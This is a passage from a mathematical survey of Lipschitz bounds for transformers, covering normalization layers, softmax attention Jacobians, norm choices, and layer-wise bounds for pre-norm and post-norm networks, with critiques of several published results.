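and normalization multiplies neither part by more than $1/s^2$. The difficulty is to find $s$. The input to a normalization step is often a residual sum, and nothing in the architecture prevents the terms of the sum from cancelling. A guarantee for every possible input therefore has to fall back on $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* uses a larger constant, adopted from Kim and colleagues, with an additional factor of $(d^2-2)/d$. At width 1024 this factor is almost 1024, which raises the constant from 316 to about 324,000. The derivation above shows that the factor is unnecessary for Euclidean lengths. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) also relies on a positive $\varepsilon$. Its proof bounds $1/\sigma(x)$ by $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which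 makes the constant independent of the length of the input string. This bound also affects what such a model can learn, as a later section explains.

Although its slope can be steep, normalization strictly limits the size of its output. The squared length of $c/\sigma(x)$ is

$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2/d+\varepsilon}<d,$$

however long the token vector was. This is where the limit $B$ from the previous section comes from. It also limits how far two outputs can be apart. At width 1024 with $\gamma=1$, the distance is less than $2\sqrt{1024}=64$, whatever the inputs. The Lipschitz bound of 316 improves on this only when the inputs are less than about 0.2 apart. For larger changes, the size limit is the stronger of the two statements, although a product of Lipschitz constants makes no use of it.

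RMSNorm divides $x$ by $\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d+\varepsilon}$ without subtracting the mean. The same calculation, with $x$ in place of $c$, gives the same bound, $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The worst case is now the zero vector. Unlike with LayerNorm, adding a constant to all entries changes the output, so RMSNorm's output is insensitive to changes in one fewer direction.

If $\varepsilon=0$, neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm has a Lipschitz constant. For example, a vector of length 0.001 and its negative are 0.002 apart, but at width 1024 RMSNorm maps them to opposite vectors of length 32, which are 64 apart, so the distance grows by a factor of 32,000. This factor increases without limit as the vectors get shorter. LayerNorm has the same problem near vectors whose entries are all equal. Qi and colleagues designed the LipsFormer transformer to have a Lipschitz bound, but according to Newhouse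 and colleagues, its official implementation sets $\varepsilon=0$ where it normalizes queries and keys, which may make any bound impossible. Newhouse and colleagues removed normalization from their own models and limited the norms of the weight matrices instead.

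## Bounding softmax attention on inputs of limited size

Attention multiplies its input by itself, as $x^2$ does, so a Lipschitz bound for it needs a limit on the size of the tokens.

### Why no bound holds for all inputs

Kim and colleagues show this first for tokens that are single numbers. Suppose there are two tokens, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=R$, and all the head's weights are 1. The first token's scores, $x_1x_1$ and $x_1x_2$, are both 0, so it attends equally to both tokens and its output is $R/2$.

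Now move $x_1$ slightly. If the softmax weights stayed fixed, the output would change at the rate $p_{11}=1/2$. But the score $x_1x_2$ rises at the rate $R$, while the score $x_1^2$ has slope zero at $x_1=0$. By the softmax formula, the weight on the second token therefore grows at the rate $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot R=R/4$. This weight multiplies a value of $R$, which adds $R^2/4$ to the derivative:

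$$\frac{\partial o_1}{\partial x_1}=\frac{R^2}{4}+\frac12 .$$

The rate is 1.5 at $R=2$ and 100.5 at $R=20$, and it has no upper limit.

The output rises steeply only over a short range. At $R=20$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises its output from 10 to 17.6, but the output can't exceed 20 because it is an average of the two tokens. A larger $R$ makes the softmax weight saturate sooner, which shortens the steep range. The Lipschitz constant still depends on the steepest point, however short the range around it.

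The term $R^2/4$ is the variance of the numbers 0 and $R$ under equal weights. With $n$ tokens, one of them zero, the derivative is $1/n$ plus a constant times the variance of all the tokens, which has no upper bound. For token vectors, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. The Jacobian is unbounded in every $\ell_p$ norm because one of its entries is unbounded. Kim and colleagues also show that adding biases to the queries and keys does not make it bounded. A causal mask does not either, because if the token $R$ comes first and the zero token second, the second position attends to both and the calculation is the same.

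### The limit that normalization provides

The derivative of softmax attention is bounded on any bounded set of inputs, and in a transformer, normalization limits the input size to $B$. But the bound on the derivative depends on $B^2$, which is 1024 after RMSNorm at width 1024, where $B=32$.

The example above used a zero token, which RMSNorm with scale 1 never produces from a nonzero input if $\varepsilon=0$. But attention on the sphere of radius $B$ can still be about as steep. Suppose the scores depend only on the first coordinate of each token, $s_{ij}=x_{i,1}\,x_{j,1}$, the values are the tokens themselves, and the tokens are $(0,B)$, $(B,0)$ and $(-B,0)$. The first token scores 0 with all three and attends to them equally. If it moves along the sphere in the direction of the first coordinate, its output moves at the rate $\tfrac23B^2+\tfrac13$, so normalization makes the Lipschitz constant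 finite but not necessarily small.

Castin and colleagues note that one can move the scale of RMSNorm into the query, key and value matrices, which leaves attention acting on vectors of length 1. A bound for unit-length tokens covers only the attention part, although they suggest that it covers normalization as well. A bound for the combination also has to include the step from $x$ to $x/\|x\|$, whose slope $1/\|x\|$ grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero.

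### The Jacobian and its two paths

The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. Write

$$A=\frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad s_{ij}=x_j^\top A\,x_i ,$$

and let $\bar x_i=\sum_jp_{ij}x_j$ be the average token that position $i$ sees. If the tokens change by small vectors $\Delta x_j$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij}=x_j^\top A\,\Delta x_i+x_i^\top A^\top\Delta x_j .$$

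The first term comes from the query, the second from the key. The softmax formula turns these changes into changes in the weights, and the product rule gives

$$\Delta o_i=\underbrace{W_V\sum_jp_{ij}\,\Delta x_j}_{\text{value path}}\;+\;\underbrace{W_V\sum_jp_{ij}\,(x_j-\bar x_i)\,\Delta s_{ij}}_{\text{score path}} .$$

This is the full Jacobian of one head, in the form that Castin and colleagues use. With a causal mask, the sums run over only the visible positions.

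The score path vanishes if all the tokens that position $i$ attends to are equal, because then $x_j-\bar x_i=0$ and shifting weight between them changes nothing. It also vanishes if position $i$ puts all its weight on one token, because $\bar x_i$ is then that token and the sum is again zero. The score path is strong when a position splits its attention between tokens that are far apart.

The query part of the score path is $W_VC_iA\,\Delta x_i$, where $C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the weights $p_{ij}$. This matrix generalizes the variance in Kim and colleagues' proof to higher dimensions. Its norm is at most $B^2$, because a variance cannot exceed the mean square.

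### A bound on the largest token change

Emadi bounds the two paths in the max-token norm. Let $\delta$ be the largest Euclidean length of any $\Delta x_j$. (The norm also divides by $\sqrt d$, but the layer's input and output have the same width, so this factor cancels.)

For the value path, the softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so

$$\Big\|\sum_jp_{ij}W_V\Delta x_j\Big\|\le\sum_jp_{ij}\,\|W_V\|\,\delta=\|W_V\|\,\delta .$$

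The score path takes three steps. A score is a dot product of a query and a key, each of which can change while the other has length at most $\|W_Q\|B$ or $\|W_K\|B$:

$$|\Delta s_{ij}|\le\frac{\|W_Q\Delta x_i\|\,\|W_Kx_j\|+\|W_Qx_i\|\,\|W_K\Delta x_j\|}{\sqrt{d_h}}\le\frac{2B\,\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\delta .$$

The softmax turns a largest score change into a total weight change that is at most $\theta$ times as large, where $\theta\le1$ is Emadi's softmax factor:

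$$\sum_j|\Delta p_{ij}|\le\theta\,\max_j|\Delta s_{ij}| .$$

These weight changes multiply values no longer than $\|W_V\|B$:

$$\Big\|\sum_j\Delta p_{ij}\,v_j\Big\|\le\|W_V\|\,B\,\sum_j|\Delta p_{ij}| .$$

Together, the two paths give the bound for one head:

$$L_{\text{head}}\le\|W_V\|+\theta\,\frac{2B^2}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|\,\|W_V\| .$$

We set $\theta=1$ to get a bound over all inputs of length at most $B$. At width 1024, with heads of width 64 and all three spectral norms equal to 1, the score path contributes $2\cdot1024/8=256$ to the bound and the value path only 1.

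In the scalar example with tokens 0 and $R=20$, moving both tokens by $\delta$ moves the first output by $101\,\delta$, a rate of 101, while the bound is $1+2\cdot400=801$. If the sequence instead has one token at 0 and many others, half at 20 and half at −20, the variance approaches 400 as the sequence grows, and the rate approaches 401. The bound in the scalar case is therefore at most about twice the true constant when the sequence is long enough.

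The derivation extends to biases and rotary position embeddings. A bias on the keys adds the same number to every score in a row, so it leaves the attention weights unchanged, as Castin and colleagues point out. A bias on the values shifts every output equally, so it cancels in the difference between two outputs. A bias $b_Q$ on the queries can make them longer, so the factor $2\|W_Q\|B$ becomes $2\|W_Q\|B+\|b_Q\|$. Rotary position embeddings encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the sequence. Rotations preserve length, so every step of the derivation still holds.

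Without rotary embeddings we can also use the norm of the product $A$, which is at most $\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|/\sqrt{d_h}$ and can be much smaller. With $\alpha=\|A\|B^2$, the bound for $\theta=1$ becomes

$$L_{\text{head}}\le\|W_V\|\,(1+2\alpha).$$

The number $\alpha$ has a simple meaning: no score can exceed it in absolute value.

### Where the sequence length went

This bound does not depend on the number of tokens $n$. In the value path, an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, however many there are. In the score path, the derivation measures the change in a row of scores by its largest entry, and the change in the weights by the sum of the sizes of their changes. With these two measures, Emadi's softmax factor is at most 1 for a row of any length. If we measured the change in the scores by its Euclidean length instead, $n$ equal changes of size $\delta$ would count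 as $\sqrt n\,\delta$, and the bound would depend on $n$.

The $\sqrt n$ in Frobenius bounds can reflect a real effect. When every position copies the same token, a change to that token reaches all $n$ outputs. Emadi therefore overstates the case in calling the $\sqrt n$ spurious on the grounds that transformers handle long sequences without becoming less stable. The Frobenius norm measures the total change across tokens, while the max-token norm measures only the largest change to any one token. Which norm matters depends on how the outputs are used next.

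### Several heads and the output matrix

A layer stacks the outputs of its $H$ heads and multiplies them by $W_O$. Emadi adds the bounds of the heads:

$$L_{\text{attn}}\le\|W_O\|\sum_{h=1}^HL_h .$$

The rule for stacked outputs gives a smaller number, because the squares add:

$$L_{\text{attn}}\le\|W_O\|\Big(\sum_{h=1}^HL_h^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This holds in the max-token norm as well as the Frobenius norm, since each token's head outputs are stacked separately. For 16 heads with a bound of 257 each and $\|W_O\|=1$, the sum of the heads' bounds is 4112, and the root of the sum of their squares is 1028.

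A third version, which Castin and colleagues take from Kim and colleagues, splits $W_O$ into the blocks $W_O^{(h)}$ that act on the separate heads:

$$L_{\text{attn}}\le\sum_{h=1}^H\|W_O^{(h)}\|\,L_h .$$

The blockwise sum gives a better bound when a head with a large Lipschitz bound has an output block of small norm. Suppose one of two heads has a bound of 100 and an output block of norm 0.01, while the other has a bound of 1 and a block of norm 1. The blockwise sum is 2, but the root of the sum of squares times $\|W_O\|$ is at least 100. All three bounds are valid, so we can compute each and keep the smallest. We can also replace $\|W_O^{(h)}\|\,\|W_V^{(h)}\|$ with the norm of the product of the two matrices, since no nonlinear operation comes between them.

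None of these formulas accounts for heads whose changes cancel each other. Castin and colleagues leave a finer analysis of how heads interact to future work.

### Bounds in the Frobenius norm

For one unmasked head and tokens of length at most $B$, Castin and colleagues prove

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{(4n+1)\,\alpha^2+n} .$$

They state the same bound for a causal mask, with $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$. Their proof for the unmasked case also gives $n+1$, so the bound with $n+1$ holds in both cases.

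The proof shows where $n$ comes from. Let $r_i^2=\sum_jp_{ij}\|\Delta x_j\|^2$ be the average squared change that position $i$ sees. The value path moves output $i$ by at most $\|W_V\|\,r_i$. The part of the score path that runs through the keys adds at most $\alpha\|W_V\|\,r_i$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the part that runs through the query adds at most $\alpha\|W_V\|\,\|\Delta x_i\|$. To get the Frobenius norm, we sum squares over all positions:

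$$\sum_ir_i^2=\sum_jc_j\,\|\Delta x_j\|^2,\qquad c_j=\sum_ip_{ij} .$$

Here $c_j$ is the total attention that token $j$ receives. The $c_j$ add up to $n$, so a single $c_j$ can be as large as $n$ if every position puts all its attention on token $j$.

The factor $\sqrt3$ comes from bounding the square of a sum of three terms by three times the sum of their squares. The triangle inequality does better. With $c$ for the largest $c_j$, it gives

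$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|\,\big((1+\alpha)\sqrt c+\alpha\big),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the head at the given sequence. For uniform unmasked attention $c=1$, and the bound is $\|W_V\|(1+2\alpha)$, the same number as in the max-token norm. For uniform attention with a causal mask, the first token receives $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, which is about 7.5 at 1024 tokens. In the worst case $c$ approaches $n$, and the bound grows like $\sqrt n$.

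#### Sequences that reach √n

This growth is real. Castin and colleagues construct a sequence for which a head with $W_V=I$ has

$$\|J\|\ge\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2\gamma B^2}} .$$

The number $\gamma$ is the larger of $-\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}/8$, where $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest real eigenvalues of $A$. If $A$ has a negative eigenvalue $-\gamma$ with unit eigenvector $u$, the sequence has one token at $Bu$ and all the others at $-Bu$. Each of the others scores $\gamma B^2$ with the token at $Bu$ and $-\gamma B^2$ with one another, so it attends mostly to the token at $Bu$, provided there are not too many others. Moving that one token then changes almost every output. For a positive eigenvalue, one token sits at $Bu$ and the rest at $\tfrac12Bu$. The gap between the scores is then smaller, which is why $\gamma_{\max}$ is divided by 8.

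If $n\le1+e^{2\gamma B^2}$, the lower bound is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. For 1024 tokens, this condition requires $\gamma B^2$ to be at least about 3.5, and Castin and colleagues found values in the hundreds for pretrained BERT and GPT-2. At such values, some sequence has a local Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt n$, but not every sequence does. For example, if all the tokens are equal and $W_V=I$, the local Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 at any length.

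#### Bounds without the sequence length

If the scores are small, no token can attract everyone's attention, and the growth with $n$ eventually stops. Castin and colleagues state a length-free bound for unmasked attention, based on calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\|W_V\|\,(1+3\alpha)\,e^{2\alpha} .$$

Its derivation treats a sequence as a probability distribution over token vectors and measures how far the token vectors of one sequence must move to form another. This approach, known as mean-field, also covers the limit of infinitely many tokens.

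For finite sequences there is a shorter route. All scores lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so no softmax weight exceeds $e^{2\alpha}/n$, and no token receives more than $c=e^{2\alpha}$ in total. The bound with $\sqrt c$ then becomes

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\|W_V\|\,\big((1+\alpha)\,e^{\alpha}+\alpha\big),$$

which is smaller than the published one for every $\alpha>0$. It also comes close to what is possible. When $n$ is about $e^{2\gamma B^2}$, Castin and colleagues prove a lower bound that approaches $\tfrac12\gamma B^2e^{\gamma B^2}$ for large $B$. If $\gamma=\|A\|$, this is $\tfrac12\alpha e^\alpha$, about half of the upper bound.

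For masked attention, Castin and colleagues give the same length-free formula, but it fails when the scores are close to zero. Take two tokens, $A=0$ and $W_V=I$. The formula gives 1. The first output is $x_1$ and the second is $(x_1+x_2)/2$, so moving $x_1$ by 1 changes the outputs by 1 and $\tfrac12$, a total of $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.12$ in the Frobenius norm. The proof compares the two sequences only at the current position, although a masked output depends on all earlier positions too. A length-free bound does exist. Row $i$ has $i$ visible tokens, so its weights are at most $e^{2\alpha}/i$, and Hardy's inequality says that taking running averages at most doubles the Euclidean length of a sequence of numbers. The result is

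$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\|W_V\|\,\big((2+4\alpha)\,e^{2\alpha}+\alpha\big).$$

Length-free bounds matter in theoretical arguments that must cover inputs of every length. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) use one in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* to prove that a fixed transformer can memorize only a limited amount from a prompt, however long the prompt is. Their argument needs the constant to be finite but does not depend on its exact value.

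#### Very long token vectors

Castin and colleagues also consider scaling all the tokens up by the same factor $R$. The scores grow like $R^2$, so for large $R$ each position puts nearly all its weight on the token with the highest score. The score path's contribution then decays exponentially fast, and the local Lipschitz constant is at most $\|W_V\|\sqrt n$ times a factor that tends to 1. The exceptions are sequences in which tokens tie for the highest score at some position. These have measure zero, so a sequence drawn at random from the ball would almost surely not be one of them.

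This is consistent with the proof that the constant grows like $R^2$, because the zero token in that proof has all its scores tied, which makes it one of the exceptions. With the other token at 20, moving the zero token to 2 changes its scores to 4 and 40. Its attention weight on itself drops to about $10^{-16}$, and the score path falls from 100 to less than $10^{-12}$. The large-radius theorem applies to one sequence at a time as it grows. At any finite size there are sequences near a tie where attention is steep, so the theorem gives no bound for the whole ball.

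### Comparing the bounds

The table gives the bounds for $n=1024$ and $\|W_V\|=1$. The column $\alpha=1$ represents a head with weak scores, and $\alpha=100$ is closer to a trained model. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives the bound in the third row.

| Bound | Norm | Formula | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, unmasked | Frobenius | $\sqrt{3((4n+1)\alpha^2+n)}$ | 124 | 11,087 |
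| The same with $n+1$ | Frobenius | $\sqrt{3((n+1)\alpha^2+n)}$ | 78 | 5,546 |
| Yudin and colleagues | Frobenius | $\sqrt n\,(1+2\alpha)$ | 96 | 6,432 |
| Triangle inequality, $c=n$ | Frobenius | $(1+\alpha)\sqrt n+\alpha$ | 65 | 3,332 |
| Length-free, published | Frobenius | $(1+3\alpha)e^{2\alpha}$ | 30 | $2\cdot10^{89}$ |
| Length-free, from $c=e^{2\alpha}$ | Frobenius | $(1+\alpha)e^{\alpha}+\alpha$ | 6.4 | $3\cdot10^{45}$ |
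| Emadi, with $\theta=1$ | Max-token | $1+2\alpha$ | 3 | 201 |

The two length-free rows apply to unmasked attention. All the others also hold with a causal mask.

Among valid bounds in the Frobenius norm, the smallest is the best. The length-free bounds are smaller than the $\sqrt n$ bounds only when $n$ is large compared with $e^{2\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, the published length-free bound is smaller than the published $\sqrt n$ bound from about 60 tokens on. At $\alpha=100$, no sequence that fits in a computer is long enough, so the $\sqrt n$ bounds are better.

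The 3 in the last row bounds the largest change in any output token relative to the largest change in any input token. If every token moves by $\delta$, no output moves by more than $3\delta$. The input change then has Frobenius size $32\delta$ and the output change at most $96\delta$, so the Frobenius ratio is also at most 3. If only one token moves by $\delta$, the input change has Frobenius size $\delta$, but the max-token bound still allows all 1024 outputs to move by $3\delta$, a Frobenius change of $96\delta$. In general, converting a max-token bound to a Frobenius bound multiplies it by $\sqrt n$, which turns Emadi's bound into exactly the formula in the third row. At $\alpha=1$ the sharper length-free bound rules out the $96\delta$ change, because the scores are too weak for one token to move all the outputs that far.

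The right norm depends on the disturbance. The max-token norm suits rounding errors, which change every token by a similar small amount. When the limit is on the total squared change to an image, the Frobenius norm is appropriate. If only one token changes, both norms give the input change the same size, up to a factor of $\sqrt d$, so the choice depends on whether the largest change to any output token or the total change across all of them matters.

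### A local bound that uses the attention weights

All the entries in the table cover every sequence of limited size. For one given sequence we know the softmax weights, and Yudin and colleagues use them. Let $X$ be the matrix of the token vectors, $P$ the matrix of softmax weights, and $M_i=\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top$ the softmax Jacobian for row $i$. Their bound, with spectral norms throughout, is

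$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|\,\Big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\|M_i\|\Big).$$

The first term is the value path. Its factor $\|P\|$ lies between 1 and $\sqrt n$, and $\|P\|^2$ is at most the largest total attention $c$. The second term is the score path, where the factor of 2 again accounts for queries and keys.

To estimate $\|M_i\|$ with little computation, they prove that it is at most $p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in the row. Suppose one token has weight 0.9 and a hundred others share the rest equally. This bound gives 0.0909, and the true norm is at least 0.09, the largest diagonal entry of $M_i$. The row-sum bound $2p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$ gives 0.18. In ViT-L, a large image model, the new bound exceeded the true norm by 3.5% on average, while the row-sum bound exceeded it by 85%. The largest weight alone overestimated the norm about 21-fold.

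Yudin and colleagues compared their local bound for the whole head with earlier bounds in every head and layer of ViT-L, on 5000 images of 196 tokens each. Theirs was the smallest throughout, by a considerable margin. One of the earlier bounds, from work on a training method called Specformer, is very loose. It grows with the cube of the sequence length when the tokens have fixed length, and at 1024 tokens and $\alpha=1$ it exceeds a billion. The local bound was also smaller than the $\sqrt n$ bound of Castin and colleagues, which is a more meaningful comparison.

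The gain depends on the data, because $\|X\|^2$ can be as large as $nB^2$, which happens when all the tokens point in the same direction. If a row also splits its attention evenly between two tokens, so that $\|M_i\|=\tfrac12$, the score term is $n\alpha$. At 1024 tokens and $\alpha=1$, the bound can be as high as 1056, far above the 124 in the table. With random directions, 1024 tokens of width 1024 give $\|X\|^2\approx4B^2$. At $\alpha=100$ the bound is then at most about 430, compared with 3,332 for the best general bound in the table. Yudin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound grows faster with $n$ and rely on the measurements to support it.

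Language models may benefit less than ViT-L did. The bound uses the largest $\|M_i\|$ over all rows, and Nair measured values very close to the maximum of $\tfrac12$ for some rows in GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B. In heads with such a row, the softmax factor is almost equal to its worst-case value, so any gain has to come from $\|X\|$ and $\|P\|$.

Castin and colleagues have a local bound too, which uses the distances between tokens instead of the weights. If no two tokens are more than $r$ apart and no vector $Ax_i$ is longer than $\rho$, then

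$$\|J\|\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{(\rho^2r^2+1)\,n+\rho^2r^2} .$$

It accounts for the score path vanishing when all tokens are equal. For 1024 equal tokens, however, it gives $55\,\|W_V\|$, although the true value is $\|W_V\|$, because it also covers the case where every position attends to the same token. The bound of Yudin and colleagues gives $\|W_V\|(1+2\|A\|\,\|x\|^2)$ for the same sequence, where $x$ is the repeated token. Their bound accounts for the attention being uniform but not for the tokens being equal.

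A local bound holds at one sequence, and attention can be much more sensitive to its input at a nearby one. In the scalar example with $R=20$, the score path is negligible when the first token is at 2 and contributes 100 when it is at 0. To bound the effect of a disturbance of a given size, we need a limit on the local bound at every sequence within that distance, which means bounding how far the softmax weights can move.

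## Combining residual blocks into a bound for the layer and the network

To combine the bounds for attention and the MLP into a bound for the whole layer, we must also account for the residual additions and the normalization. We measure all distances between sequences in this section in the max-token norm, so the bounds don't depend on sequence length.

### One residual block

If a block $f$ has the Lipschitz bound $L$, the triangle inequality limits the sum $x+f(x)$ from both sides:

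$$(1-L)\,\|x-y\|\;\le\;\big\|x+f(x)-y-f(y)\big\|\;\le\;(1+L)\,\|x-y\| .$$

The right half is the Lipschitz bound $1+L$. The left half is useful only when $L<1$, in which case it implies that the block maps different inputs to different outputs.

A residual block $x+f(x)$ stretches a difference between inputs by the full $1+L$ only if $f$ moves its output in the same direction as the input moved. Suppose $f$ turns every vector by 90 degrees and shrinks it to a tenth of its length, so that $L=0.1$. By Pythagoras, the block then stretches every difference by $\sqrt{1+0.01}\approx1.005$. Twenty-four such blocks in a row stretch it by about 1.13, but multiplying their $1+L$ bounds gives $1.1^{24}\approx9.8$.

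The residual block can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 or less if changes in $f(x)$ offset changes in $x$. For example, let $f(x)=-h\nabla E(x)$, so that the block takes a gradient descent step on a convex function $E$ whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $M$. This step never increases Euclidean distances if $hM\le2$, although the sum rule gives $1+hM$, which can be as large as 3. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* builds both attention and MLP blocks as gradient steps, which makes the model Lipschitz by construction, and proves that such transformers can approximate any function in a Lipschitz-constrained class. Standard transformers do not have this structure, so for them we need $1+L$.

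### Pre-norm and post-norm layers

Let $\lambda$ be a Lipschitz bound for normalization, at worst $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$. In a pre-norm layer, a change in the input reaches attention through the normalization, which gives $\lambda L_{\text{attn}}$, and the skip connection adds 1. The MLP step works the same way, and the two steps follow one another, so their bounds multiply:

$$K_{\text{pre}}=(1+\lambda L_{\text{attn}})(1+\lambda L_{\text{MLP}}).$$

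In a post-norm layer the normalization acts on the whole sum, including the skip connection:

$$K_{\text{post}}=\lambda^2(1+L_{\text{attn}})(1+L_{\text{MLP}}).$$

Emadi proves both formulas. He assumes an activation with slope at most 1, so for GELU, $L_{\text{MLP}}$ must include the factor of 1.129. If the two normalizations in a layer have different scales, each step has its own $\lambda$.

The pre-norm formula holds for every input, while the post-norm formula needs a separate limit on the inputs to the first layer.

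The scale $\gamma$ affects the pre-norm bound through both $\lambda$ and $B$. Doubling $\gamma$ doubles both, and since the score path of attention contains $B^2$, its contribution to the bound grows eightfold. Doubling the query, key and value matrices would have the same effect, because $\gamma$ can be absorbed into them.

The post-norm bound is larger than the pre-norm bound when $\lambda>1$ and smaller when $\lambda<1$. Unlike the pre-norm bound, it can fall below 1.

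### A network the size of GPT-2

The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of width 768, with 12 attention heads of width 64. Suppose every matrix has spectral norm 1, counting each head's query, key and value matrices separately, and let $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. Then $B^2=768$, and the score path of one head contributes

$$\frac{2B^2}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\frac{2\cdot768}{8}=192 .$$

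With a contribution of 1 from the value path, each head has a bound of 193. Emadi's rule adds the bounds of the 12 heads, which gives $12\cdot193=2316$ for attention. The MLP has a bound of 1.129. The table shows the bound for the pre-norm layer with LayerNorm's worst-case slope, $1/\sqrt\varepsilon\approx316$, and with a slope of 1.

| | $\lambda=316$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention step, $1+2316\,\lambda$ | 732,000 | 2,317 |
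| MLP step, $1+1.129\,\lambda$ | 358 | 2.13 |
| One layer | $2.6\cdot10^8$ | 4,930 |
| Twelve layers | $10^{101}$ | $2\cdot10^{44}$ |

A final normalization and the matrix that produces the next-token scores would each add another factor.

Normalization dominates the first column, contributing a factor of $316^2=10^5$ per layer, or $10^{60}$ over the network. Attention contributes about $10^{40}$, and the MLPs contribute less than a factor of 5. Changing $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ would raise the bound by twelve orders of magnitude but would hardly change the output for ordinary token vectors. Attention dominates the second column, and nearly all of its contribution comes from the score path. The MLP steps account for about four of the 44 orders of magnitude.

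The slope of 1 depends on the entries of every token vector having a standard deviation of at least 1 wherever the model normalizes, which the architecture does not guarantee.

Post-norm gives $4.9\cdot10^8$ per layer and $2\cdot10^{104}$ for the network at the worst-case slope. At slope 1 the two layouts have the same bound.

We can lower these figures without new assumptions by using the rule for stacked outputs, which replaces the sum over heads with the square root of the sum of squares. The attention bound falls from 2316 to 669. This reduces the bound for the network by a factor of $12^6$, about three million, to $3\cdot10^{94}$ at the worst-case slope and $7\cdot10^{37}$ at slope 1.

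In practice, a Lipschitz bound of $10^{101}$ is weaker than a simple bound based on the size of each block's output. Each attention block adds a vector no longer than $\sqrt{12\cdot768}=96$ to a token, and each MLP adds one no longer than 27.7, so twelve layers add at most 1,485. If two inputs differ by $\delta$, their outputs therefore differ by at most $\delta+2970$. The Lipschitz bound is tighter only for $\delta$ below about $3\cdot10^{-98}$, which is far smaller than the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about $10^{-45}$.

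### Similar bounds, different gradients

Pre-norm and post-norm have similar layer bounds, but deep post-norm models are harder to train because of how gradients propagate through the layers. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposed Jacobian of each layer in turn. Transposing a matrix preserves its spectral norm, so a Lipschitz bound also limits how much the gradient can grow, but not how much it can shrink. For example, a layer that halves its input and a layer that doubles it both satisfy a bound of 2, but after 36 such layers their gradients differ by a factor of $4^{36}$.

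Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of the $k$-th block, including the normalization before it in the pre-norm case, and let $N_k$ be the Jacobian of the $k$-th post-norm normalization. Emadi compares the two products:

$$\prod_k(I+J_k)=I+\sum_kJ_k+\dots,\qquad \prod_kN_k(I+J_k)=\prod_kN_k+\dots$$

The pre-norm product contains the identity as a separate term, so part of the gradient reaches the early layers unchanged. In the post-norm product, every term includes the Jacobians of all the normalizations. The identity term alone does not prevent the gradient from vanishing, since a block with $J_k=-I$ would cancel it. Emadi therefore describes the difference between pre-norm and post-norm as structural, not as a quantitative bound.

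His explanation of the decay in post-norm, that LayerNorm removes certain directions from the gradient, is less convincing. Removing the constant direction 72 times removes no more than removing it once, and the other direction that LayerNorm suppresses is only one of more than a thousand. A more likely cause is the factor $1/\sigma$. Suppose a normalized token vector has a standard deviation of 1, and the block adds an unrelated vector of the same size. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, and normalization divides by it. Along the skip connections alone, 72 normalizations shrink a gradient by a factor of $2^{36}$, about 70 billion. Paths through the blocks can make up for some of this loss.

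The same calculation favours pre-norm, because the running sum keeps growing and each later normalization has a smaller slope. If the variance rises by 1 with every block, the $k$-th normalization has a slope of $1/\sqrt k$. For 24 blocks with $L=1$, the product of the terms $1+1/\sqrt k$ is about 1,100, compared with $2^{24}\approx17$ million for a constant slope of 1. This estimate describes typical inputs and is not guaranteed for every input.

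#### The 774-million-parameter comparison

In the first version of his paper, Emadi trained both layouts at 774 million parameters, with 36 layers of width 1280. He trained each model on 5,000 batches of 64 sequences, about 330 million tokens of web text, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

Gradient size varied smoothly from layer to layer in the pre-norm model, but in the post-norm model it was close to zero in layers 1 to 30 and then rose sharply near the output. One post-norm run had a spike at step 2400 that reached five times the gradient-clipping threshold. Such spikes were rare, averaging 0.3 per post-norm run, and none occurred with pre-norm.

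The final losses averaged 51.45 for pre-norm and 61.15 for post-norm. The paper labels them cross-entropy, but they cannot be the usual loss per token, because guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8. They could be sums over the 16 small batches that make up one training step, which would mean losses of 3.22 and 3.82 per token. They could also be perplexities, the exponential of the loss, which would mean 3.94 and 4.11. Pre-norm has the lower loss in both cases, but the gap is 0.61 in the first and 0.17 in the second, so the reported advantage of 16% has no clear meaning.

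Emadi also estimated the attention sensitivity of each layer as the product of $\theta$, $B^2$ and the norms of the four attention matrices. The median was about 94,000 for pre-norm and 2,700 for post-norm, and he concludes that pre-norm tolerates more sensitivity. However, for pre-norm he uses the size of the running sum as $B$, although attention receives normalized vectors there. Most of the growth he measured in the pre-norm estimate comes from this term, which does not belong in the bound. The product of the four matrix norms roughly tripled in both models.

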